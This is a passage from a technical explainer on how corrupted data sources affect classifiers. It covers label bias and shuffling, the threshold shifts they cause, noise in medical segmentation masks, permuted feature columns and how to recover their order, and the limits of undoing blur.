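| Shuffled labels | q(1 − π) | qπ |
| Fair coin tosses | q/2 | q/2 |

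The two rates add up to q in every row, and only the split between them differs. Under label bias, all errors go in one direction, which Diochnos calls "one-sided classification noise". Every "not black" label in the pooled data is therefore correct, because it must come from a clean source. With π = 0.4 and half of the data corrupted, only 57% of the "black" labels are correct. If shuffling had corrupted the same half, 70% of the "black" labels and 80% of the "not black" labels would be correct.

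### How the decision threshold moves

A learner trained on clean data makes the fewest mistakes by predicting class 1 whenever η(x) is above one half. Pooled training shifts this threshold. Since the corrupted sources in the 2019 experiments were a random choice, a photograph's features give no hint of which kind of source it came from. Among the pooled examples with features x, a share 1 − q comes from clean sources and has label 1 with probability η(x). The remaining share q has label 1 with a fixed probability c, whatever the features are. For label bias c = 1, for shuffling c = π, and for fair coin tosses c = 1/2. The probability that an example with features x has the recorded label 1 is therefore

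η′(x) = (1 − q)η(x) + qc.

With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the learner predicts 1 when η′(x) exceeds one half. Solving for η(x) gives the condition

η(x) > (1/2 − qc)/(1 − q).

The threshold is (1/2 − q)/(1 − q) under label bias and (1/2 − qπ)/(1 − q) under shuffling. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) proves a more general formula for class-dependent flipping, (1/2 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀). Substituting the rates from the table above gives the same two thresholds.

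In the 2019 experiments, pooled training used all 60 groups, including the reference set. Corrupting 10, 20 or 30 of them gives a corrupted fraction q of 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2.

| Corrupted share q | Label bias | Shuffling, π = 0.5 | Shuffling, π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Label bias lowers the threshold by q/(2(1 − q)). Shuffling raises it by (1 − 2π) times that amount, so the learner predicts class 1 less often when class 1 is rare and more often when it is common. When q exceeds 1/2, label bias pushes the threshold below 0, and the learner always predicts class 1. With π = 0.3, shuffling pushes the threshold above 1 once q exceeds 0.71, and the learner always predicts class 0. If the corruption affects only a fraction p of the examples in each bad source, qp replaces q in these formulas. For example, if half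 the sources have label bias in a fifth of their examples, qp is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.44.

A shifted threshold changes a prediction only if η(x) lies between the old threshold and the new one. In the one-pixel example, η takes just two values, and label bias does not raise the error until it affects 46% of the data. The threshold then drops below 0.08, the learner labels every photograph "black", and the error jumps from 16% to 60%. Shuffling does not raise the error in this example until q reaches 71%, when the learner labels every photograph "not black" and the error becomes 40%. With 100 features, η takes many values and the error rises more gradually.

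These thresholds describe a learner that averages over many similar examples. A large neural network can instead memorise individual wrong labels, so its predictions may not follow η′(x). *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that nearly all the wrong labels were memorised.

### One-sided errors and a weaker signal

A simple case shows which mistakes the learner makes. Suppose that η(x) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that π = 0.5. If the learner's threshold is t, false positives make up (1 − t)²/2 of all test examples and false negatives make up t²/2. Under label bias, the thresholds in the table above give these errors on clean test data:

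| Corrupted share q | Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 1/6 | 0.40 | 18.0% | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 28.1% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

All the additional mistakes are false positives, and false negatives become rarer. More data from the same sources would not help, because the learner is converging to the wrong threshold. If the labels in those sources are shuffled instead, the errors match the top row for every q, given enough data. Both corruptions change half of the labels in a corrupted source here, so the number of wrong labels doesn't reliably indicate the harm.

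Shuffling does more harm when one class is rare. Suppose instead that low values of η(x) are more common than high ones, with a density that falls linearly from 2 at η = 0 to zero at η = 1, so the base rate is one third. A learner trained on clean data finds half of the class-1 examples. If half of the data has shuffled labels, the threshold on η rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the learner finds only 26% of them. The total error rises from 25% to just 27%, so someone who looked at accuracy alone could miss most of the damage.

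The main cost of balanced shuffling is a weaker signal. With π = 0.5, the formula for η′(x) becomes η′(x) − 1/2 = (1 − q)(η(x) − 1/2). Every recorded probability moves towards one half, and the learner needs more examples to tell which side it is on. A theorem by Angluin and Laird, which Diochnos proves in the survey, says how many are enough. It assumes a finite set H of candidate models, one of which is perfect on clean data, and labels that flip independently at a rate no higher than ρ. The learner chooses the model that disagrees with the fewest training labels. That model has a clean error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is at least

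2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²).

Balanced shuffling of a share q of the labels corresponds to ρ = q/2, so the last factor is (1 − q)². With 1,000 candidate models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 2,100 examples with almost no noise and about 8,500 when half the labels are shuffled.

Half of those 8,500 examples are clean, which is twice as many as the learner would need if it trained on clean examples alone. By this measure, discarding the shuffled half is better than keeping it, because N pooled examples are equivalent to only (1 − q)²N clean ones, while discarding the shuffled examples leaves (1 − q)N. The comparison is only approximate, since the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. Discarding the shuffled sources also requires knowing which ones they are.

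With 10 corrupted sources, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) found that training on the pooled data did significantly worse than their own method, which gives suspicious sources less weight, on 61 of the 85 tasks under label bias but on only 4 under shuffling. These results fit the difference between label bias, which moves the threshold, and shuffling, which weakens the signal.

### When noise preserves the ranking of models

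Learners choose between models by comparing how well each one fits the training labels. Wrong labels make every good model look worse, but this is harmless if the best model still fits the labels best. Angluin and Laird proved that it does under random classification noise, where each label is flipped with the same probability ρ, which is below one half.

The proof takes two lines. Let e be the clean error of a model h. The model disagrees with a recorded label either because the label is right and h is wrong, which has probability (1 − ρ)e, or because the label is wrong and h is right, which has probability ρ(1 − e). Together these make

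ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, a model with a lower clean error also has a lower expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels. If ρ = 0.25, models with clean errors of 10%, 20% and 40% disagree with 30%, 35% and 45% of the noisy labels, so the gaps between them shrink by half. Diochnos points out that the result holds even when none of the candidate models is perfect.

Balanced shuffling has this property because both classes suffer errors at the same rate, q/2. Label bias does not, and the reason is visible in the expected disagreement for a general c:

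(1 − q)e + q[(1 − c)P(h(x) = 1) + cP(h(x) = 0)].

When c = 1/2, the bracket equals one half for every model, so it does not affect their ranking. For any other c, a model gains by predicting the favoured label more often. Under label bias, the bracket is the share of examples that the model labels 0.

When π = 0.5, a model that always answers 1 is wrong half the time. If label bias affects half of the data, this constant model disagrees with 25% of the recorded labels, while a good model that is wrong on 10% of each class disagrees with 0.05 + 0.25 = 30%. A learner that minimises disagreement would therefore choose the constant model, as it would whenever label bias affects more than about 44% of the data. Shuffling can have the same effect when the classes are unbalanced. With π = 0.3, a model that is wrong on 10% of examples and predicts class 1 for 30% of them disagrees with more recorded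 labels than a model that always answers 0 once more than 62.5% of the data has shuffled labels.

The theorem is about the number of mistakes, but most learners minimise a smoother loss. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the effect of uniform flipping on such a loss. Let ψ(t) be the loss when the model gives the recorded label a score of t and the opposite label a score of −t. The expected loss on noisy labels is 1 − 2ρ times the clean loss, plus ρ times the average of ψ(t) + ψ(−t). If that sum is the same for every t, the noise doesn't change how models rank by expected loss. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the sum is 1.39 at t = 0 and 3.10 at t = 3, so the added term penalises confident predictions.

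This matters for the 2019 classifier, which minimises a logistic loss. A linear model often cannot match η′(x) exactly, and the penalty can then change which linear model has the lowest loss, even under balanced shuffling. Lee and Barber show that the penalty works like regularization, a standard way to discourage extreme models. A few wrong labels can therefore improve a learner that has no other regularization. For example, they can help when a straight line separates the classes perfectly and logistic regression would otherwise keep increasing its weights without limit. The benefit lasts only while the number of wrong labels is small, roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size.

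The best model can also stay the best when noise changes the ranking of the others. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) defines "class-preserving" noise as noise that leaves the most probable label unchanged for every x, and shows that this is the weakest condition under which the best possible classifier stays the same. Whether label bias meets this condition depends on the data. In the one-pixel example, label bias meets it until q reaches 46%, but if some photographs have η(x) just under one half, even a small q violates it.

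Label bias also preserves the order of the examples. Because η′(x) rises with η(x) as long as q is below 1, the photographs most likely to show black animals are still the most likely to be recorded as "black". *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting the particle showers that telescopes record, likewise argues that under class-dependent flipping in general, the learner can find a good scoring function from noisy labels, and the only difficulty is choosing the threshold.

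Whether biased labels change the ranking of models therefore depends on the measure of success. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) studied the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in the two classes. They proved that the balanced error on corrupted labels is an increasing linear function of the balanced error on clean labels, even when the noise depends on the class. In the example with π = q = 0.5, the good model has a balanced error of 23% on the biased labels and the constant model has 50%, so the good model ranks first again. The ranking is also preserved under the AUC, the probability that a random class-1 example scores higher than a random class-0 example. A learner who selects models by either measure need not know how much of the data is corrupt. The ranking by ordinary error can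 change, and anyone who wants to minimise that error must find the right threshold by other means.

### Noise types with more than two classes

Most experiments on label noise use ten or more classes and compare symmetric noise, which spreads wrong labels evenly over the other classes, with asymmetric noise, which sends them mainly to particular classes. Symmetric noise is the most similar to shuffling labels when all classes are equally common. With ten such classes, shuffling makes each example equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so on average nine in ten of the new labels are wrong.

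A published noise rate may not equal the share of labels that are wrong. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) picks the new label only from the other classes, so 40% noise means 40% wrong labels. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes symmetric noise as including the true label among the options, although its formula excludes it. If the true label is an option, 40% noise makes 36% of labels wrong with ten classes and 20% with two.

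An older comparison, *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. For class-dependent noise, the experimenters based the label changes on a trained network's mistakes, so they most often swapped labels between similar classes. For feature-dependent noise, they changed the labels of individual pictures that resembled another class. Accuracy on a clean test set was as follows:

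| Share of labels changed | Uniform | Class-dependent | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 43% |

Under uniform noise, the network still reached 81% accuracy with three quarters of its labels wrong, because the class-preserving condition held. A quarter of the pictures of each garment kept the correct label and each of the nine wrong labels got only about 8%, so the correct label was still the most common. Class-dependent noise concentrates the wrong labels on a few similar classes, so a wrong label can become more common than the correct one. Under this noise, accuracy fell from 80% to 47% as the noise rate rose from 55% to 65%.

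The effect of training set size was what the threshold argument suggests. At a noise rate of 35%, using all the training pictures instead of 1% of them raised accuracy from 70% to 89% under uniform noise. Under feature-dependent noise, accuracy rose from 66% with 1% of the pictures to 77% with 10%, then stopped improving. More data makes up for a weak signal, but it also reinforces a wrong label if noise has made that label the most common one.

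Recent work still finds asymmetric noise harder than symmetric noise. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites an earlier result in which 20% class-dependent noise reduced test accuracy by up to about 20%. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* attributes the difficulty to wrong labels that are visually plausible. The concentration of errors in one wrong class probably matters as well. With ten classes and a 40% noise rate, 60% of each class's examples keep the correct label. Symmetric noise gives each of the nine wrong labels about 4%, while noise that sends every error to one class gives that label 40%.

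Some asymmetric benchmarks contain a small version of label bias. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* relabels 40% of the trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as "automobile", but no automobiles as "truck". If a picture must be one or the other, the formula of Natarajan and colleagues implies that an ideal learner trained on these labels would call it an automobile whenever the chance that it is one exceeds (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

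### Biased and permuted annotations in medical images

In image segmentation the label is a mask that marks, for example, which pixels of a brain scan show a tumour. A mask can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no label can. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) compared errors that average out with errors that do not. They called an error biased if it changed the masks in a consistent way. Their data were 7,729 brain-scan slices with a tumour and 8,475 without, and they trained four kinds of network on damaged masks. They measured success with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the sum of their areas.

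The unbiased error was a random warp of each mask, with no preferred direction. Mild warping had no measurable effect, and even unrealistically strong warping lowered the Dice score by only 4% to 6%. The biased error was a shift of every mask by the same number of pixels. A 5-pixel shift lowered the score by about 10%. A 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the networks and by 27% for the fourth, GenSeg, which also learns to turn scans with tumours into healthy-looking ones and back, a task that needs no masks.

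They also removed about half of each tumour from its mask. Always removing the left side lowered the score by 5% to 8%. Removing a rectangle of random size and position, which sometimes left the mask almost intact, did not lower the score.

Vorontsov and Kadoury tested a form of shuffled labels by randomly permuting the masks among a given percentage of the training images. This lowered the Dice score far more than deleting the same percentage of the data, which agrees with the estimate above that shuffled examples are worse than no examples. The rarity of tumour pixels may add to the harm. If 5% of pixels show tumour and half of the masks are permuted, the formula for shuffling puts the threshold for marking a pixel as tumour at 0.95, which would leave most tumours unmarked. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the networks were trained on a loss derived from the Dice score rather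 than on the number of wrong pixels.

Vorontsov and Kadoury classed permutation as a biased error, although a random shuffle has no preferred direction. It may have looked so harmful compared with the warps because they permuted the masks only once but drew a new warp each time a mask came up in training. The network therefore trained on many warped versions of the same mask and could average over them. Human annotators' mistakes are fixed, as the permutation was, so the experiment probably overstates how well networks cope with random errors in real annotations.

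*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), a newer study of heart ultrasound images, also found that systematic label errors did more harm than random ones, though the difference was smaller. A standard segmentation network stayed fairly accurate when the errors affected randomly chosen parts of the heart in each image, and deteriorated more when they were systematic. But it still performed reasonably well when the systematic error was incomplete masks, much as the brain-scan networks had lost only 5% to 8% when the left half of every tumour was missing.

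## Permuted features

The wrong column order makes no difference to many models trained on a permuted source alone, but it does harm when a learner merges that source with correctly ordered data.

### Three kinds of shuffling

"Shuffling the features" can mean three different operations. The four animals from the first section, with the same invented features, show how they differ:

| | Gorilla (black) | Chimpanzee (black) | Polar bear (not black) | Fox (not black) |
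|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) |
| One fixed order for every example | (0.4, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) |
| A fresh order for each example | (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.9, 0.3) |
| First column shuffled across examples | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.9) |

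Here, "permuted features" means that the feature columns are reordered in the same way for every example. In the clean data, the black animals are those whose first feature is above 0.5. After the reordering, the same rule works on the second column. Every relation among the features, and between each feature and the label, still holds under the new column numbers.

If each example's features are shuffled into a different order, no column has a consistent meaning, and in the table no threshold on a single column separates the black animals from the others. Each example keeps only its set of values, and therefore their sum, maximum and minimum, which can still be useful. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network to tell which of three large photo collections a picture came from, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The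 network was right for 82.0% of intact pictures, 58.5% when the pixels of every picture were shuffled into the same order, and 52.2% when each picture had its own order. A network that saw only each picture's average colour reached 48.5%, so most of the useful information left after shuffling each picture separately was probably colour.

Shuffling one column moves values between examples instead of between features. Analysts do this on purpose to compute permutation importance, a measure of how much a trained model relies on a feature. They shuffle that feature's column in the test data and record how much the model's error rises. The column keeps its mean and spread but loses its link to the label and to the other columns. The other columns are unchanged, so in the table a second feature below 0.5 still identifies the black animals. Shuffling all the columns together, so that each animal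 receives another animal's complete set of features, has the same result as shuffling the labels.

### Why the source looks healthy from inside

A linear model can make up for permuted features by permuting its weights. The regularized logistic regression in the 2019 experiments also penalizes large weights, but the usual penalties (the sum of the squared weights or of their absolute values) don't depend on the order of the weights. If the model is trained on the permuted source alone, it therefore makes the same prediction for every photograph as it would with the columns in the right order.

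The same holds for several other methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares examples by distance, and the distance between two photographs is the sum of their differences over all features, regardless of order. A decision tree splits on the most useful column, wherever it is. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a dataset and tests on the rest, gives the same error inside the source as before the fault.

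If the same faulty program puts the features in the same wrong order during both training and deployment, the error does no harm. But if an engineer later corrects the program without retraining the model, the columns will no longer match the model's weights.

### One weight for two features

A linear predictor with two features is enough to work out what merging does. Let the label y be +1 for black animals and −1 for the others, with both equally common. The first feature, x₁, is y plus noise, and the second, x₂, is noise alone. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The model predicts "black" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and training finds the weights that minimise the average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)².

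Now let a share q of the data come from sources with the two features exchanged. The first column of the merged data holds the informative feature in the clean sources and pure noise in the others, but it has only one weight. Because the two columns are uncorrelated, each weight equals the average of label times column, divided by the average of the squared column:

w₁ = (1 − q)/(2 − q), w₂ = q/(1 + q).

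With clean training data, the two weights are 1/2 and 0, but when half the data is permuted, both are 1/3. On clean test data, the second weight then adds only noise to the score, and the error rises from 15.9% to 24.0%.

The damage depends on how the exchanged features relate to the label. In the last two columns of the next table, the second feature is also informative. It is either y plus noise, like the first, or −y plus noise, so it is high when the first is low. The figures are errors on clean test data for models trained on plenty of data.

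| Permuted share q | Second feature is pure noise | Second feature agrees with the first | Second feature opposes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1/6 | 17.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1/3 | 19.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1/2 | 24.0% | 7.9% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 29.8% | 7.9% | 92.1% |

Exchanging two features that play the same role has no effect. Exchanging two opposed features has the same effect as reversing the source's labels. It multiplies both weights by 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of the data that is permuted, so every prediction stays the same while q is below one half and reverses once q exceeds it.

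A random permutation of 100 features mixes such cases, and on average leaves one feature in its own column. Most features land in the column of a feature they have little to do with, so the column with pure noise is probably the best guide. The effect also depends on whether the faulty sources share the same permutation. Konstantinov and Lampert describe a single permutation for all the corrupted examples, so their corrupted sources all pull the weights towards the same wrong model. If each source had its own permutation, the misplaced weight would spread over many columns and probably do less harm.

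A more flexible model can sometimes avoid the conflict. If one feature always lies between 0 and 1 and the other between 100 and 200, a decision tree, unlike a linear predictor, can use the values to identify the order of an example's features and apply a separate rule to each order.

### Models that depend on the order

A fully connected network, like a linear model, treats its inputs as an unordered list. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every input, and training starts from random weights that don't depend on the input's position. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, across a picture, combining each pixel with its neighbours and using the same weights everywhere. Permuting the pixels separates neighbours that the network would have combined.

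Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, measured the difference by applying one fixed pixel permutation to all the training and test pictures of three standard datasets:

| Dataset | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, permuted | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
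| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Permuting the pixels of CIFAR-10 images lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 32 points, to below that of the fully connected network. Its accuracy remained far above the 10% expected from guessing, because images of the same class still resemble one another pixel by pixel. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels they combine, did slightly better, at 62%. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that convolutional networks can use locality to easily learn some problems that fully connected networks of reasonable size can hardly learn.

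Networks that cut a picture into patches depend only partly on the order of the pixels. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) introduced a network that applies one set of weights to the pixels inside every patch and another set to combine the patches. Its accuracy did not change when the experimenters reordered the patches and applied the same permutation to the pixels inside each patch. When they permuted the pixels across the whole picture, accuracy fell by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a ResNet, a convolutional network.

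A vision transformer, which also works on patches, showed the same pattern in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024). Removing all information about where each patch belongs lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2%. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when 10,000 pairs of pixels, 40% of the total, were swapped, and to 57.6% when nearly all were. The paper tentatively attributes this to the network using the same weights at every location, which helps only if the pixels at different locations are arranged in comparable ways. A version that treated every pixel as its own patch worked well on intact pictures, so the network did not need neighbouring pixels to be grouped in advance.

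Whether a model trained and tested on a permuted source shows normal accuracy depends on the type of model. The 2019 experiments used a linear classifier on 100 features with no spatial order, so permuting them destroyed no spatial structure. A convolutional network relies on the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, so one trained on permuted pixels would have poor accuracy even within that source, which would give its developer a reason to look for the fault.

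### Supervised and self-supervised learning

The training method matters as well as the architecture. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compared ordinary training on labels with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. Contrastive methods make two altered copies of a picture, such as by cropping it in two different places, and train the network to give both copies similar outputs.

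The experimenters divided each CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, into a grid of patches. In global shuffling, they moved the patches but left each one intact. In local shuffling, they kept the patches in place and permuted the pixels inside them. The order was random but the same for every picture, including the test pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with labels, and for 200 or more without, so that most methods had similar accuracy on intact pictures.

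| Method | Intact | Global, 4 × 4 grid | Global, 8 × 8 grid | Local, 4 × 4 grid | Local, 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 89.5% | 76.1% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| MoCo-v2 | 88.7% | 67.2% | 60.5% | 63.4% | 76.9% |
| BYOL | 88.4% | 67.5% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 88.9% | 68.3% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 75.3% |
| DINO | 84.8% | 64.3% | 55.8% | 58.6% | 69.0% |

The finer grid makes shuffling the patches more harmful, because it breaks the picture into smaller pieces, but it makes shuffling pixels within each patch less harmful, because the pixels can't move as far. The supervised network lost the least accuracy in every test except the mildest local shuffle, where it tied with MoCo-v2. On ImageNet-100, a larger set of 100 classes, MoCo-v2 lost an average of 28% of its accuracy across eight kinds of shuffling and brightness distortion. The losses listed in the paper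 for the supervised network average 11%, although the paper's text gives 6.65%.

Cropping explains most of the gap. When images are shuffled before they are cropped, each random crop cuts a different window out of the scrambled picture, so the network no longer sees the pieces in one fixed order. Contrastive learning depends on such crops far more than supervised learning does. When the experimenters cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCo-v2's accuracy under the 8 × 8 global shuffle rose from 59% to 73%; the same setup reached 83% on intact pictures. This result helps explain the gap, but cropping first isn't possible when the training pictures arrive already shuffled.

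The study also shows that test data from the same source as the training data can reveal little about accuracy on intact pictures. After 50 epochs of supervised training under the 8 × 8 global shuffle, the network's accuracy was 71% on pictures shuffled in the same way and 37% on intact pictures. The test on intact pictures classified each one by its nearest neighbours in the network's output.

These are small networks from 2022, and some later work has trained networks specifically to unscramble images. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) trained networks to undo one fixed pixel permutation, using the original pictures as targets. *Learning to Perceive "Where"* (2026) trained networks to predict where parts of a picture belong, which made them better at restoring the order of shuffled patches and at recognising the restored pictures.

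### Finding the original order

The easiest way to recover a permutation is to find one example in both orders. Anyone who has one of the source's photographs can compute its 100 features in the correct order and compare them with the source's record. If the 100 values are all different, this one photograph is enough to recover the whole permutation.

Without such an example, the learner faces 100! possible orders, a number with 158 digits. There is no need to try them all. The learner can compute the mean and variance of each column, in the source and in the reference set, and look for the pairing in which they agree best. Take three features with invented statistics:

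| | Reference feature 1 (mean 0.8, s.d. 3.0) | Reference feature 2 (mean −0.5, s.d. 1.5) | Reference feature 3 (mean 0.1, s.d. 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source column 1 (mean 0.2, s.d. 1.5) | 2.61 | 0.49 | **0.02** |
| Source column 2 (mean 0.7, s.d. 2.9) | **0.02** | 3.40 | 2.61 |
| Source column 3 (mean −0.4, s.d. 1.4) | 4.00 | **0.02** | 0.25 |

Each cell contains the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations. The learner must choose exactly one cell from each row and each column to minimize the total, which is known as the assignment problem. Standard algorithms solve it in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of features, or about a million steps for 100 features. In the example, matching on standard deviations alone would have paired source columns 1 and 3 with the wrong features, and including the means corrects this.

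Principal components suit the method because their variances differ. But variances estimated from 500 examples are noisy. For normally distributed features, the ratio of two such estimates is typically off by about 9%. If each component had 2% less variance than the one before it, so that the last had about a seventh of the variance of the first, variance alone would place a component only to within about five positions. The means also help. Components computed from a source's own data always have mean zero in that data, but Konstantinov and Lampert computed theirs from ImageNet, and the average animal photograph may differ from the average ImageNet picture. Two estimates of the same mean, each from 500 examples, typically differ by 6% of a standard deviation, so even modest differences between features are detectable. The learner can also compare each feature's mean within each class, because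 the labels are correct.

Theory gives a rough idea of how different the features must be for their order to be recovered. In one model, each of n features is described by d noisy statistics, and the distance between features is measured in units of the noise. According to a 2016 result by Collier and Dalalyan, recovery of the complete order is very likely if the distance between the two most similar features exceeds a constant times the larger of (d log n)^(1/4) and √(log n). With 100 features and two statistics, these two terms are 1.7 and 2.1. All 4,950 pairs must be this far apart, so one nearly identical pair is enough to prevent perfect recovery. Such a pair may not matter much in practice if the two features also have similar weights in the model.

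*Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation* (Galstyan, Karagulyan and Minasyan, 2026) extends the result to the case where one set of items also has an unknown scale and shift, for example after a change of units or sensor calibration. The method estimates the scale and shift from the overall spread and average of the two sets, then matches the items. In the paper's demonstration, this estimation step raised the share of items matched correctly from 3% to 95%. If the items' noise levels do not differ too much, the unknown scale and shift barely increase the separation required.

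Their correction uses one scale for all items, whereas standardising each feature separately gives every feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which erases the differences that matching relies on. One of the methods that Konstantinov and Lampert compared with their own standardises each source in this way. It can remove a source's shift or change of scale, but it leaves the permuted columns in the wrong order and makes the right order harder to recover.

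After standardisation, the learner has to tell features apart by the shape of their distributions, their relationship with the label and their correlations with other features. If two features are interchangeable in the full joint distribution, no method can tell them apart, but swapping them does no harm because the distribution of the data stays the same.

*CO-Optimal Transport* (Redko, Flamary and colleagues, 2020) uses the whole table instead of summary statistics. The method matches the examples and the features of two datasets at the same time, and computes a distance between the datasets. For two tables of equal size with equal weights, the distance is zero exactly when reordering the rows and columns of one table gives the other. Finding the best match may be computationally intractable, so the algorithm alternates between improving the match between examples while the feature match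 is fixed and doing the reverse. This always reaches a stopping point, but it may not be the best match.

Redko and colleagues matched two collections of handwritten digits, one with 256 pixels per image and the other with 784. The algorithm had no information about which pixels were neighbours, yet it mapped nearby pixels to nearby pixels, and 67% of the matches between images paired images of the same digit. A source and a reference set that contain different photographs never match perfectly, so the correct order has to be identified by its closer match. In *Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport*, Tran, Janati and colleagues (2022) made the method more robust to noise and used it to align both the samples and the features of single-cell measurements.

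A learner can recover the order of permuted pixels without a reference set, because neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to have similar values. In *Kaleidoscope*, Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2020) trained a layer to reorder the pixels of permuted CIFAR-10 pictures so that the results varied as smoothly as possible. A convolutional network reached 73.7% accuracy on the permuted pictures, 93.6% with the learned reordering in front of it, and 94.9% on unpermuted pictures. Smoothness can't distinguish a picture from its mirror image, since both are equally smooth. Consistent mirroring would not harm a network trained only on the recovered pictures, but merging them with correctly ordered ones would still require a reference picture to tell left from right. The 100 features of the 2019 experiments have no neighbours, so this method could not recover their order.

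## Blur, dead pixels and swapped colour channels

Anyone with the damaged pictures can undo a channel swap exactly and fill in most dead pixels, but can sharpen only the coarser patterns of a blurred picture. None of these repairs is possible with only the 100 features that Konstantinov and Lampert computed from each photograph, because 100 numbers are far too few to reconstruct a picture.

### Blur

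In the weighted average that produces Gaussian blur, a pixel that lies x columns and y rows away gets the weight

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)) / (2πσ²).

Stripes show most clearly what this does. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness, with long waves for large patches of colour and short ones for edges and fur. If a wave repeats every T pixels, its angular frequency is ω = 2π/T, and blurring multiplies its strength by

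exp(−σ²ω²/2).

The wave keeps its period and position. Short waves lose the most because the average then covers several bright and dark stripes, which cancel.

With σ = 6 and stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, ω is 0.785, the exponent is −11.1 and the factor is 0.000015. The strongest wave an 8-bit picture can hold swings about 127 steps above and below middle grey. Blurring reduces that swing to 0.002 of a step, and rounding to whole numbers then removes it.

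In theory, you can sharpen the picture by dividing by the same factor. For these stripes that means multiplying by about 66,000, so an error of a hundredth of a step would grow to more than 600 steps, in a picture that has only 256. Practical methods therefore don't try to restore the weakest waves. The Wiener filter, a standard method, multiplies each wave by H/(H² + r), where H is the blur factor and r is the power of the noise divided by the power of the original wave. This is nearly 1/H when H² is much larger than r, which restores the wave, but the result stays close to zero when H² is much smaller than r. The table assumes r = 0.0001, so the original wave had 100 times the amplitude of the noise.

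| Stripes repeat every | Strength after blur (σ = 6) | Strength after blur and Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.0015% | 0.0002% |
| 10 pixels | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 12 pixels | 0.7% | 34% |
| 16 pixels | 6% | 97% |
| 24 pixels | 29% | 99.9% |
| 48 pixels | 73% | nearly 100% |

The change from lost to restored is abrupt and falls between 10 and 16 pixels. The filter would restore a gorilla's outline but not the texture of its fur. Results for real photographs are somewhat worse than those in the table, because fine detail in photographs is weaker than coarse patterns even before blurring, which makes r larger where H is small. The filter also needs the value of σ, which the learner may have to estimate. Neural networks trained to sharpen pictures give crisper results, but the extra detail is a guess based on their training pictures and may not match the real animal.

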